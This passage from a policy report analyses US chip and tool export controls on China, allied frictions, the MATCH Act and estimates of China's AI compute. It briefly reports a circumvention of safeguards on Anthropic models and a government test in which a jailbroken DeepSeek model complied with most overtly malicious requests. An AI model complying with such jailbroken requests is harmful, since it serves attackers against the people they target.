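| Netherlands | ASML's EUV scanners, which nobody else makes, and most of the best DUV scanners | An EUV prototype and a DUV scanner in testing |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron's coating, deposition and etching machines, Nikon's DUV scanners, light-sensitive films | Chinese toolmakers, which are strongest in etching and deposition |
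| South Korea | HBM from SK Hynix and Samsung, two of the three main makers | CXMT and XMC |
| Taiwan | TSMC's factories, which make 80–90% of chips below 7 nanometres | SMIC |
| Germany | Zeiss's lenses and mirrors and Trumpf's lasers, which go into ASML's scanners | Parts built for the EUV prototype |

Germany matters to the controls mainly as a supplier to the Netherlands. Its most important parts go to ASML's factory there, so whether they end up in China depends largely on Dutch export licences.

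### How American law applies abroad

Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can require licences for foreign goods made with American technology. It can also require them for foreign goods whose American parts exceed a set share of their value, usually a quarter for sales to China. In addition, BIS restricts what American staff can do for advanced Chinese chip plants.

Together, these rules could cover nearly every advanced tool. ASML builds light sources for its scanners in San Diego, and every modern machine contains chips designed with American software. But Washington has refrained from using all of this authority against its closest partners. When it extended its licence requirements to more foreign-made tools in December 2024, it included those from South Korea and Taiwan but exempted those from Japan and the Netherlands, which had controls of their own.

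Even where the United States has the authority to apply its rules abroad, it needs other governments' help to enforce them. BIS can fine a foreign company or cut off its American parts, but it can't search a warehouse in Rotterdam or question a repair engineer in Osaka. It relies on the other country's customs records, inspectors and courts, as it does against diversion through Southeast Asia. A government that thinks an American rule is illegitimate can give less help. The European Union also has a blocking statute, which forbids European companies to obey certain foreign laws, so far mainly American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. If the EU added an American rule on chipmaking tools to that list, ASML would have to break either American or European law.

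### A gap in one country's rules

Suppose an advanced Chinese factory has two deposition machines, one from Applied Materials of California and one from Tokyo Electron, and both need a new pump. Applied Materials can't send an engineer without an American licence. A Japanese engineer working for Tokyo Electron isn't bound by the rule on American staff, so unless Japan also requires a licence for repairs, the Japanese machine will be running again within days. The factory's managers will remember this when they order their next machines, and the American rule will then have moved sales from California to Japan while hardly slowing the factory.

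For any one kind of tool, the supplier country with the loosest rules determines what China can get. But a factory needs every kind of tool, so a coalition could stop it by fully withholding just one. The ban on EUV scanners has worked so well because they have a single supplier. The ban has less effect on less advanced chips, because multi-patterning lets a factory make up for poorer scanners with more deposition and etching, and several countries sell machines for both.

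American rules have gaps too. American Compass points out that the strictest country-wide controls cover only the most advanced tools, and that Chinese companies are good at hiding who the real buyer is. It adds that BIS approved most applications to sell tools even to companies on its restricted lists. An ally that sees those approvals may reasonably ask why its own companies should refuse the same customers.

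### Tool sales to China

China has bought far more foreign chipmaking tools since the controls began. According to SEMI, the industry's trade association, equipment sales in China rose from $28.3 billion in 2022 to $36.6 billion in 2023 and $49.6 billion in 2024. The table shows how much the largest toolmaker in each of the three main supplier countries sold in China, based on company accounts. The percentages are shares of each company's total sales.

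| Year | ASML (Netherlands) | Applied Materials (United States) | Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €2.9 billion (14%) | $7.3 billion (28%) | about 24% |
| 2023 | €7.3 billion (26%) | $7.2 billion (27%) | about 44% |
| 2024 | €10.2 billion (36%) | $10.1 billion (37%) | about 42% |

In 2025 China's share of sales fell to about 30 per cent at Applied Materials. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it was nearly a third at ASML. Applied Materials' financial year ends in October, and Tokyo Electron's ends the following March.

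In the first full year after the American rules of October 2022, Applied Materials' sales to China were flat, while ASML's grew two and a half times and China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales almost doubled. This fits American toolmakers' complaint that their rivals gained from looser rules, but it doesn't prove it. ASML was also filling old Chinese orders as other customers postponed theirs, and Chinese factories were stockpiling before the Dutch and Japanese rules took effect. Much of the equipment also went to plants making older chips, which the controls were not meant to stop.

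The American Compass paper cites more worrying figures from the House Select Committee. China bought 70 per cent of the DUV scanners that ASML sold in 2024, and five Chinese chip companies under American restrictions were among the top customers of every leading toolmaker from 2022 to 2024. The paper also reports that restricted Chinese companies accounted for 45 per cent of the combined revenue of four toolmakers. This must mean their revenue from China, because all Chinese customers together made up less than 45 per cent of total revenue in nearly every case in the table. Even so, much of the toolmakers' business in China was with companies that Washington had already restricted.

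### Rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in products such as strong magnets, lasers and polishing powders. Chipmaking scanners use such magnets to move the wafer into place. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply of rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of the metals, including dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets working at high temperatures. Officials decide case by case, so they can delay one company's shipment and approve another's without announcing any sanction.

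In October 2025 Beijing extended its export controls to five more rare earths and claimed authority over foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. It would individually review licence applications connected with advanced chips or the tools for making them. Beijing had in effect copied the American method of controlling foreign goods based on what they contain, and applied it to the same supply chain.

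The threat worked within weeks. After Presidents Xi and Trump met in South Korea, China paused the October measures for a year, and Washington suspended its new rule on companies half owned by listed firms. China's pause now runs to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The American suspension ends on the same day, which suggests both governments treat the two measures as a trade. China's April 2025 licensing requirements remain in force.

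China has similarly paused its general ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the pause lasts until 27 January 2027, though China still refuses sales for military use.

China has used rare earths to win a concession from Washington, but the Netherlands and Japan have not repealed their controls on chipmaking tools. This leverage may also weaken as China uses it, because each threat gives other countries more reason to pay for mines and refineries, even if these can't match Chinese prices. Mines and refineries take years to build, so the leverage should last through the period when Huawei needs it most.

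### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers use by the hundred in each vehicle. At the end of September 2025, the Dutch government took the power to block the company's decisions because it feared Wingtech would move technology and production to China. Washington contributed to this decision, because Wingtech was on the Entity List and the new ownership rule would have extended the restrictions to Nexperia.

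Within days Beijing stopped exports from Nexperia's plant in China, which packages most of the company's chips. The chips cost a few cents each, but carmakers in several countries soon warned that they would have to halt production without them. Beijing then began to exempt civilian customers. In November 2025, about seven weeks after the exports stopped, the Dutch minister gave in to the pressure and suspended the order.

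But Wingtech has not regained control of Nexperia. An Amsterdam court had separately suspended Nexperia's chief executive, and in November 2026 it imposed further restrictions on Wingtech, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The court-appointed officials running Nexperia are looking for investors to buy a stake. They deny Wingtech's claim that they proposed splitting off the Chinese business (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026). Nexperia is also seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three others, whom it accuses of building a rival supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026).

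The case probably influences Dutch thinking, because ministers now know how quickly a Chinese embargo on ordinary components can affect European car factories. However, the case does not directly involve AI chips, and the Dutch government did not loosen its rules on ASML to settle it.

### Market access and investigations

Beijing can also threaten a foreign company's sales in China. In May 2023, seven months after the first American chip controls, it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips made by Micron, the American memory company. In December 2024, Beijing opened an antitrust investigation of Nvidia a week after Washington restricted HBM exports. The White House said that China would end its investigations of American chip companies under the truce of November 2025. Opening the investigations had done Beijing little harm and had given it something to concede in negotiations.

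Allied companies have faced the same methods. In January 2026 China opened an anti-dumping investigation of a Japanese chemical used in chipmaking and restricted exports to Japan of goods with military uses. The quarrel was over the Japanese prime minister's remarks on Taiwan, but a Japanese minister considering tighter controls on chipmaking tools could conclude that they might also bring retaliation.

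A boycott works best against companies that China can replace. A Chinese factory can buy memory from CXMT instead of Micron, or an etching machine from a Chinese toolmaker instead of Tokyo Electron. But it has no good substitute for ASML's DUV scanners, so boycotting ASML would hurt China's chipmakers at least as much as ASML. If Beijing wanted to punish the Dutch, it would make more sense to restrict rare earth exports or to block Nexperia's chip exports from China again.

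### The response to the November rule

China responded to the rule on rented chips with harsh words but mild action. On 17 November 2026 the commerce ministry said it would take countermeasures if Washington insisted on going its own way (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The threat came only days before Xi and Trump were due to meet (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026). A week after the threat, the ministry extended the pause on the metals ban.

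The extensions are short, however. China's two pauses expire on 10 and 27 January, and data centres already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February to get an American licence. Beijing can therefore wait to see how strictly BIS applies the rule, then let a pause lapse before the February deadline. Rhodium Group expects fear of Chinese retaliation to help keep Washington from committing fully to strict controls.

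### Tariffs and traded licences

Washington has caused some of the coalition's troubles. In 2025 the Trump administration set tariffs of 15 per cent on most goods from the European Union, Japan and South Korea and 20 per cent on those from Taiwan. A government that has just accepted worse terms for its carmakers will find it harder to ask its chip-equipment makers for another sacrifice. But Washington can also offer lower tariffs in return for cooperation on the controls. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, the European Union said it planned to adopt technology-security requirements in line with American ones.

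South Korea had a separate grievance, over its companies' factories in China. Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory chip factories there and for years had standing permission to bring in American tools. The United States withdrew that permission in 2025, then gave the companies annual licences for 2026. The factories kept running, but American officials can now ask for something in return each time the licences come up for renewal.

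Allies can also see Washington granting exceptions in return for money or concessions. It has taken a share of H20 sales, licensed the H200 and suspended the ownership rule in the truce. To a Dutch minister, it can look as if ASML must give up Chinese customers for security while Nvidia regains its own through negotiations. American toolmakers have the opposite complaint, that Washington restricts them more than allied governments restrict their competitors. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from the Office of Rep. Baumgartner, makes this complaint on their behalf. Both complaints are fair, and they don't conflict because the first is about chips and the second is about tools.

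### The MATCH Act

Four senators from both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to settle the second complaint by law. The act would keep China from buying "chokepoint" tools that it can't build itself, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*.

The original text, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), gives the Commerce and State Departments 60 days from enactment to list the tools and Chinese factories to control. Meanwhile, American diplomats ask each supplier country to effectively ban sales of the listed tools anywhere in China, and to require licences, normally refused, for selling to or servicing the listed factories. After 150 days, the departments must certify either that the country has done this or that diplomacy has failed. If diplomacy has failed,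 the Commerce Department itself applies American controls to that country's tools. It can also do so indirectly, for example by letting ASML have an American component only for scanners that won't go to China.

The bill would remove almost every limit on which foreign goods the United States can control at the listed factories. It would cover goods with any American content, or with a chip presumably designed or made with American technology, which describes practically every chip in every machine. China's rule of October 2025, by contrast, had a threshold of 0.1 per cent.

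The sponsors also gave allies some flexibility. The departments can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for a country that is taking verifiable steps. The country-wide ban exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China, including those of Samsung and SK Hynix. The Commerce Department can drop its controls once an ally adopts equivalent ones, but must restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally has weakened its own. The text describes a diplomatic agreement with positive incentives as the best path. American Compass suggests help in securing critical minerals as one such incentive. That would address the allies' main fear, though no mineral deal could replace Chinese supplies within 150 days.

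On 8 December 2026 the House and Senate put the measure into their drafts of the annual defence bill, according to *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026). This version keeps the 150-day deadline for allies, the servicing licences and the exemption for foreign-owned factories, and would expire after five years. Congress could vote within days. If the president signed it on 31 December, the deadline would be 30 May 2027.

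The wait gives Chinese customers time to stockpile, as Samsung's rush to ship HBM before the December 2024 deadline showed. ASML sold an average of about €4 billion of goods and services to China every 150 days in 2024, and Chinese customers would surely try to buy more if they expected sales to be cut off. The Senate text requires officials to report how they are preventing stockpiling only if they ask for the extension.

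### Licences for American AI models

On 12 June 2026 the United States gave its allies a different reason to worry when it issued a licence order that led Anthropic to switch off its Mythos and Fable models for everyone. The order made no exception for allies, and the Commerce Department had published no criteria. Woodward and Rogoyski report that officials acted after someone got around the models' safeguards and gained access to their hacking abilities. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. International customers regained access to Fable on 1 July.

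According to Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips used to train it. It may do so again. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other American developers have let the government approve who may use their most advanced systems, and an executive order of June 2026 set up a process for reviewing models before release.

The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies Europe, argues that European and Asian customers began looking for less erratic suppliers and that Chinese open-weight models are an obvious choice. A French ministry that runs Kimi K3 on its own computers has less reason to see Chinese AI as a threat, though running the model does not itself supply China with chipmaking scanners. The ministry's government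 also has less reason to accept losses to hold Chinese AI back.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States could switch off or degrade GPS for others, so Europe spent billions on its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. They conclude that coercing allies encourages them to end their dependence on the United States, and that repeated coercion speeds this up. CNAS had already given a similar warning about chips in *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), and recommended offering partners more access to American computing power to keep them from looking elsewhere. To end their dependence in chipmaking tools, allies would have to replace the American parts in machines such as ASML's. That would take many years, so Washington could probably enforce the MATCH Act for its full five-year life. But it would have less leverage the next time it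 needed Dutch cooperation.

### How the allies see it

The Dutch government objects mainly on the grounds that each country should set its own export rules, including those based on national security. "We will not simply be told what to do," the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November, according to Stan's *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (2026). He said that if the bill passes, the Netherlands will ask the US administration not to enforce it. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that he planned to seek support from other EU trade ministers, and that ten Dutch lawmakers wanted the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's reach.

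The government also has an economic reason. ASML is Europe's most valuable listed company, and Sjoerdsma says the damage would spread to chip industries in other European countries. ASML has warned Dutch MPs that the bill could backfire and provoke Chinese retaliation. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales only makes Chinese companies build their own tools faster.

Dassen's argument deserves some scepticism, because he would make it whether or not it were true. Chinese factories have already been told to buy half their tools from Chinese suppliers, so they will replace ASML as soon as they can, whatever the Dutch decide. The argument is weakest for the best scanners and strongest for simpler tools, where Chinese suppliers are close to good enough and a ban would give them customers.

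Japan and South Korea have said less in public but have similar interests. Tokyo Electron has depended on China even more than ASML has, and Japanese carmakers need Chinese rare earths. South Korea's memory companies have billions of dollars of factories inside China that Beijing could disrupt. Taiwan, by contrast, depends on the United States for its defence, so it has more to fear from annoying Washington than from losing Chinese orders.

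### Evidence that the coalition holds

Despite these complaints, the main allied controls have tightened since 2023. ASML has never shipped an EUV scanner to China. The Netherlands criticised the American rules but restricted some DUV scanners in 2023, took over licensing for two older DUV models in 2024, and added measuring and inspection equipment in 2025. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese companies now need their government's permission to supply them.

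Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that China will get around any single point of control. Smuggled and rented chips support that view, but the controls on EUV scanners have held for years. A scanner is as big as a bus and needs constant attention from its maker, the only company that builds them. These cases suggest that controls hold best where there are few suppliers and the goods are hard to hide.

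In December 2025 the US State Department also launched Pax Silica, an attempt at a more permanent group to secure the AI supply chain from minerals to data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Britain were among the first to sign its declaration. The Netherlands attended the founding meeting but did not sign at the time. The declaration is not binding and doesn't require anyone to restrict a particular tool, so it shows shared intentions more than shared enforcement. The group may help most with minerals, because members with sources of rare earths outside China would have less to fear from Beijing.

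Beijing asked Washington, not Seoul, to loosen the HBM controls. Chinese negotiators evidently thought that Samsung and SK Hynix would follow American rules whatever the South Korean government wanted.

### Which defection would matter most

In the next year or two, South Korean memory would make the most difference, because HBM supply limits production of Huawei's best chips. If Samsung and SK Hynix sold China seven million stacks a year, as many as Samsung shipped in the rush of December 2024, Huawei could finish 1.4 million more Ascend 950DTs a year, equivalent to about 700,000 H100s. This assumes that each chip uses four stacks and a fifth of the packages fail. It would raise Huawei's estimated output for 2026 by four fifths. SMIC would have to supply 3.5 million more working dies, which would take about 5,800 wafers a month if 35 per cent of dies work, or nearly 19,000 if only 11 per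 cent do.

South Korea is also one of the countries least tempted to abandon the controls. Memory is scarce everywhere, so its companies can sell every stack they make to Nvidia and its rivals, and they can't run their factories without American tools.

Over a longer period, a Dutch decision to sell EUV scanners to China would matter more, since it would remove the main limit on how good SMIC's chips can be. But SMIC would need years to use the scanners in volume production, and ASML couldn't build them for China against American wishes while it depends on American parts. The Netherlands or Japan is much more likely to defect quietly, by keeping its formal rules but still allowing repairs and spare parts that Washington wants to stop. That would preserve China's present output, which a strict servicing ban might otherwise reduce.

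An EUV sale would be the easiest of these to spot, because customs offices record the number and value of machines. ASML's EUV scanners cost an average of nearly €200 million each in 2024, more than twice as much as its best DUV scanners, so a single one would stand out in Dutch export or Chinese import data. ASML also reports China's share of its sales every quarter.

Memory sales would be harder to detect. HBM costs several times as much per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so large sales would raise the average price of South Korean memory exports to China. But the shortage has raised all memory prices, so an analyst would have to check whether the price rose faster for China than for other buyers. Finding South Korean memory made after 2024 inside a new Ascend chip would be better evidence, though smugglers might have supplied it.

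Servicing is the hardest to trace because customs data record spare parts but not visits by engineers. If, after a ban, Dutch exports of scanner parts to China fell by €500 million a year while exports to Malaysia rose by €400 million, with no new factories there to use them, the extra parts would almost certainly be going on to China. If exports fell everywhere, SMIC's output would be the next indicator to check. Its factories could run on stockpiled parts for months, so if production held steady for a year or two after a ban, either parts were still getting through or China had learned to make them.

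## Adding up the routes, and whether tighter controls widen the gap

Buying chips legally, making them at home, smuggling them and renting them abroad all give China more chips, so those routes can be added up. Distillation, skilled researchers and efficient model designs multiply that total by increasing what a developer gets from each chip. Pressure on America's allies works more slowly, by changing how many chips Huawei can make.

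Chinese companies probably have about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, roughly a seventh of the number in the United States. Strict enforcement of the controls would probably put Chinese models a few more months behind each year it lasted, unless China's own chip output grew much faster than most analysts expect.

### China's compute by source

The 2025 figures in the table come from ChinaTalk. The 2026 figures are rougher. They add the H200s delivered to ByteDance and Tencent, Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output, another year of smuggling, and Pilz and Khan's projection for rented chips. They leave out what Huawei's Chinese rivals made in 2026.

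| Source | End of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | End of 2026 (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 0.46 (0.40–0.57) | 0.5 (0.4–0.6) |
| Chinese-made chips | 0.90 (0.56–1.1) | 1.8 (1.0–2.5) |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 (0.19–1.3) | 1.0 (0.5–2.0) |
| Chips rented or leased abroad | 1.03 (0.6–1.8) | 1.7 (1.0–3.0) |
| Total | 2.8 (1.8–4.8) | 5.0 (4–7) |

The table lists each chip in only one row, based on where the chip is. A chip that a Chinese company uses in Malaysia therefore counts as rented, even if the importer lied about the customer. An Ascend with smuggled memory counts only as a Chinese-made chip. The table includes all the chips acquired since 2020, so it isn't comparable with forecasts of a single year's output. ChinaTalk doesn't subtract chips that have worn out, so its total is slightly too high.

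ChinaTalk's range for the 2025 total is wider than it needs to be. It runs from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends, which would be right only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the range narrows to roughly 2.2 to 4 million. The 2026 total allows for independent errors.

Pilz and Khan's projection has about a third of China's compute abroad, which leaves about 1.3 million B300-equivalents, or 3.3 million H100-equivalents, inside the country. The first three rows for 2026 add up to the same figure.

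Chinese companies can probably use rented chips abroad for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but distance is only a small obstacle. Rented chips are also mostly newer than those in China, so they probably deserve more weight than their number alone would give them, at least until Washington cuts off access to them.

### Rhodium's scenarios

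In December 2026 Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, estimated how two American policies would change the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms. If Washington let Chinese firms rent chips under supervision from the largest American cloud companies, the ratio in 2027 would be 7 to 1. If it strictly enforced controls on smuggling and remote access and withdrew the licences for H200 sales, the ratio would be 12 to 1. By 2030 the ratio would also depend on how well China expands its own chip production.

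| Policy | 2030, weak Chinese chip output | 2030, strong Chinese chip output |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised rental | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

The starting point fits the table of sources. The United States leads by about 11 to 1 when analysts count chips by location, so 3.3 million H100-equivalents in China imply about 36 million in the United States. Dividing that by China's total of five million, which includes rented chips, gives a ratio of 7. Without the rented chips, the ratio is 11, so strict enforcement can have most of its effect within a year, as the rentals end.

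For every 100 units of US compute in 2030, China would have 6 with strict enforcement and weak chip output. Strong output or supervised rental alone would add about 14, and both together would bring China to 33. US policy and Chinese chip output therefore matter about equally in these scenarios, but Washington can choose only the policy. Rhodium calls Chinese chip output the dominant variable towards the end of the strict scenario, since China then has few other sources of chips.

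The ratio also depends on how fast American compute grows. If the 36 million H100-equivalents grow by 50 per cent a year, the United States will have about 180 million at the end of 2030. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million in 2030. With steady growth until then, it would make about 28 million over four years, and the ratio would be about 6 to 1, close to Rhodium's 5 to 1. If American compute instead doubles every year, the ratio would be nearly 19 to 1 with the same Chinese output. Doubling is plausible, since Nvidia's output in 2026 alone exceeds all the AI compute that existed a year earlier. A ratio of 5 to 1 under strict enforcement therefore probably requires both a very successful Chinese expansion and slower American growth.

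Rhodium's measure also overstates the American lead if Chinese firms rent chips inside the United States, because it counts those chips for both countries. If all 14 units of supervised rental are in American data centres and Chinese output is strong, American users would have 86 units and Chinese users 33, a ratio of 2.6 instead of 3.

Rhodium expects a muddle rather than a consistent version of either policy, partly because technology executives' influence in Washington keeps changing. In November, for example, Nvidia's board removed Jensen Huang as chief executive, then reinstated him 11 days later after receiving "input from senior levels of the United States government", according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*. The Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips during the same period.

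### From compute to research speed

A laboratory with ten times as many chips doesn't make discoveries ten times as fast. Some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, and many of the extra experiments test less promising ideas. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and that this may make its research about 1.9 times as fast. Those figures fit the formula

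relative research speed = (relative compute)^0.5

With an exponent of 0.5, the speed of research grows with the square root of compute, so doubling the speed takes four times the compute. Pilz and Khan's estimate of ten times as much compute per leading developer would then make research 3.2 times as fast. The table applies three exponents to the ratios in Rhodium's strict scenario.

| American advantage in compute | Research speed, exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.7 |
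|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 1.6 times | 2.2 times | 3.1 times |
| 12 to 1 | 2.1 times | 3.5 times | 5.7 times |
| 17 to 1 | 2.3 times | 4.1 times | 7.3 times |

Nobody has measured the exponent well. Laboratories with more chips also tend to have more money and staff, so outsiders can't tell how much of their progress comes from the chips. The exponent probably varies, too. It should be low when a laboratory is short of good ideas and higher when it has many ideas but lacks the chips to test them. The formula applies only to the compute a company uses for research, not to its total.

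Research speed alone can't explain the gap. If American laboratories advanced 3.2 times as fast and Chinese ones had to discover everything themselves, China would cover less than four months of American progress each year and fall more than eight months further behind. Instead, its lag has averaged about seven months since 2023 without a clear upward trend. Either research speed rises much more slowly than the square root of compute, or copying makes up most of the difference. Copying very likely does, given how quickly Chinese laboratories adopt published methods and train on American models' answers.

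The same formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of strict enforcement. Rhodium projects that this would double the American advantage in 2027, from sixfold to twelvefold. With an exponent of 0.5, that would slow Chinese research by 29 per cent relative to American research. If China had been keeping pace, it would then make 8.5 months of progress in a year and fall 3.5 months further behind. With exponents of 0.3 and 0.7, it would lose about two and five months respectively. Starting from a lag of seven months, China would be 12 to 16 months behind after two years.

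That is probably near the upper end of what losing chips alone would do, because copying takes less compute than discovery and so would be affected less. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that the lag could reach nine months after November's measures, about what the formula gives for the first year with a low exponent.

### AI that does research

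Laboratories increasingly use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse results. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the effect of this at Anthropic using the company's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research was probably the main reason. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative from publication. The finding also covers only one company and one kind of task, so it doesn't establish that leading American models in general are improving twice as fast.

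Suppose American models went from improving by 14 points a year on Epoch's index to improving by 28, while Chinese models kept improving by 14. A Chinese laboratory that started six months behind would be nine months behind after a year and 15 months after two.

But Chinese laboratories use AI for research too. If their research speeds up as soon as their models reach the level at which Anthropic's began to speed up its own, they will stay six months behind. The difference in capability will still double, from 7 points to 14, because capability will be growing twice as fast. How much AI speeds up research depends on chips as well as models, since each AI researcher needs chips to run on and more chips for its experiments. A Chinese laboratory with a model as good as its American rival's but a tenth of the compute could run about a tenth as many AI researchers.

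Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that an advantage in compute therefore compounds, because more chips lead to better methods, which lead to better models, which help find still better methods. It estimates that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stopped both large-scale distillation and evasion of the controls. The rough calculation above reaches the lower part of that range without assuming faster AI research, so Anthropic's estimate is plausible. A two-year lead seems unlikely unless AI research accelerates a lot and the results stay secret.

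The American lead is most vulnerable to failures of secrecy. Parrack calls it "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by distilling models, stealing their weights or copying research secrets. If China stole the best American model, it could make up seven months in a day. It would still have fewer chips to run the model on, so the model would do less research there and the gap would open again. Stealing the next model would close it again. Faster AI research therefore makes both a lead in compute and a successful theft more valuable.

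### The case for closing the leaks

Anthropic says Chinese laboratories already have excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but lack compute and the money to pay for it. It cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying controlled American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that importing them would slow China's efforts at self-sufficiency. The executive's view is useful evidence because it comes from a likely buyer, but a buyer also has reason to stress the need.

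Anthropic also argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly, and would make governments reluctant to impose safety rules. It adds that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. In a test by the US government's CAISI, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

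The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* similarly recommends extending the American lead as AI takes over more research. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* gives the reasoning for such a recommendation, which is that a longer lead allows more time to manage the risks and strengthens the American position in international negotiations.

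IFP also argues that selling chips to China leaves fewer for American buyers. Chip factories and memory makers can't meet demand in 2026, and some customers are offering twice the usual price. About three quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so most of the capacity used to make H200s for China would otherwise have made chips for Americans. That matters to an American company waiting for chips, but it hardly changes the ratio of American to Chinese compute. Selling China 890,000 H200s would lower the ratio from about 7 to 6.1 by adding to China's total. If three quarters of those chips came out of American supply, the ratio would fall slightly further, to 6.0.

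Some estimates of how much such sales would help China should be treated with caution. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, calculates in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* that sales at the cap of 890,000 would raise China's processing power by over 250 per cent from its projected 2026 baseline. This implies a baseline of at most 356,000 H100-equivalents, which is close to older forecasts of Huawei's annual output and far below the five million China already has. Measured against five million, the increase is about 18 per cent. The sales would still equal a year of Huawei's output, in chips that are much better for training.

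### The case for selling

Jensen Huang thinks China can do without the compute that the controls withhold. In an interview discussed in ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, he argued that China already has enough to build frontier AI, because it makes most of the world's mainstream chips and can connect more of them for each job. He is right that China has enough chips to train a model like today's best. But most mainstream chips are made for cars and appliances and can't train AI models, and one training run uses a small part of the compute a laboratory needs.

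His argument about dependence is better. If Washington stops the sales, the money and effort that Chinese developers put into Nvidia's chips will go to Huawei. David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, argued in 2025 that selling weaker Nvidia chips would keep Huawei from having the giant Chinese market to itself and using it to expand abroad. Stopping sales would also reduce the revenue that pays for Nvidia's next designs. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* also cites compliance costs and the market share that American firms lose to foreign competitors.

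On this view, the controls give the United States a short lead but create a strong rival later. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* therefore treats the dispute as one about timelines, since a rival that matures in the 2030s matters only if AI has not already been decisive by then.

If Huang and Sacks are entirely right about the effect on China, its chip output would be strong under strict enforcement and weak under supervised rental. Even then, the American advantage in 2030 is 5 to 1 under either policy, on Rhodium's figures. Strict enforcement also gives the United States the larger lead in 2027, so it does at least as well up to 2030. Their case therefore depends on what happens after 2030, when a strong Chinese industry would keep growing and selling abroad.

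Huawei's shortage of memory also weakens the argument for now. A Chinese company that buys an H200 instead of an Ascend probably just leaves the Ascend for another customer. Sales of American chips can take business from Huawei only once it has chips to spare. Epoch AI forecasts that China's memory shortage will start to ease around 2028.

The Chinese government can also prevent dependence on American chips. Bresnick cites reports that Chinese officials have told laboratories to run their models on Chinese chips, while considering H200 imports for advanced research. Under that policy, Huawei keeps the large market for chips that run models for customers, and American chips go to the research where they narrow the gap most. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* describes the risk for Washington that American companies could end up financing the Chinese AI meant to replace them.

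### Whether the controls caused China's self-reliance drive

China was trying to replace foreign chips well before the United States restricted them. It set up its national chip investment fund in 2014 and announced Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that covered chips, in 2015. Huawei presented its first Ascend accelerators in October 2018, seven months before Washington put the company on the Entity List and four years before the controls on China as a whole. Anthropic cites the dates of the fund and the industrial plan to argue, correctly, that the controls did not start China's push to replace foreign chips.

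The dates don't show that the controls had no effect. Brookings' *Ball game's over* says Huawei responded to the American embargo by developing its own chip technology, which led to the phone with a SMIC-made processor in 2023. Huawei had already been designing phone processors for years, but TSMC made them. The embargo forced Huawei to work with SMIC, which gained a demanding customer and a lot of practice. In 2024 the national fund raised 344 billion yuan, about as much as in its first two rounds together.

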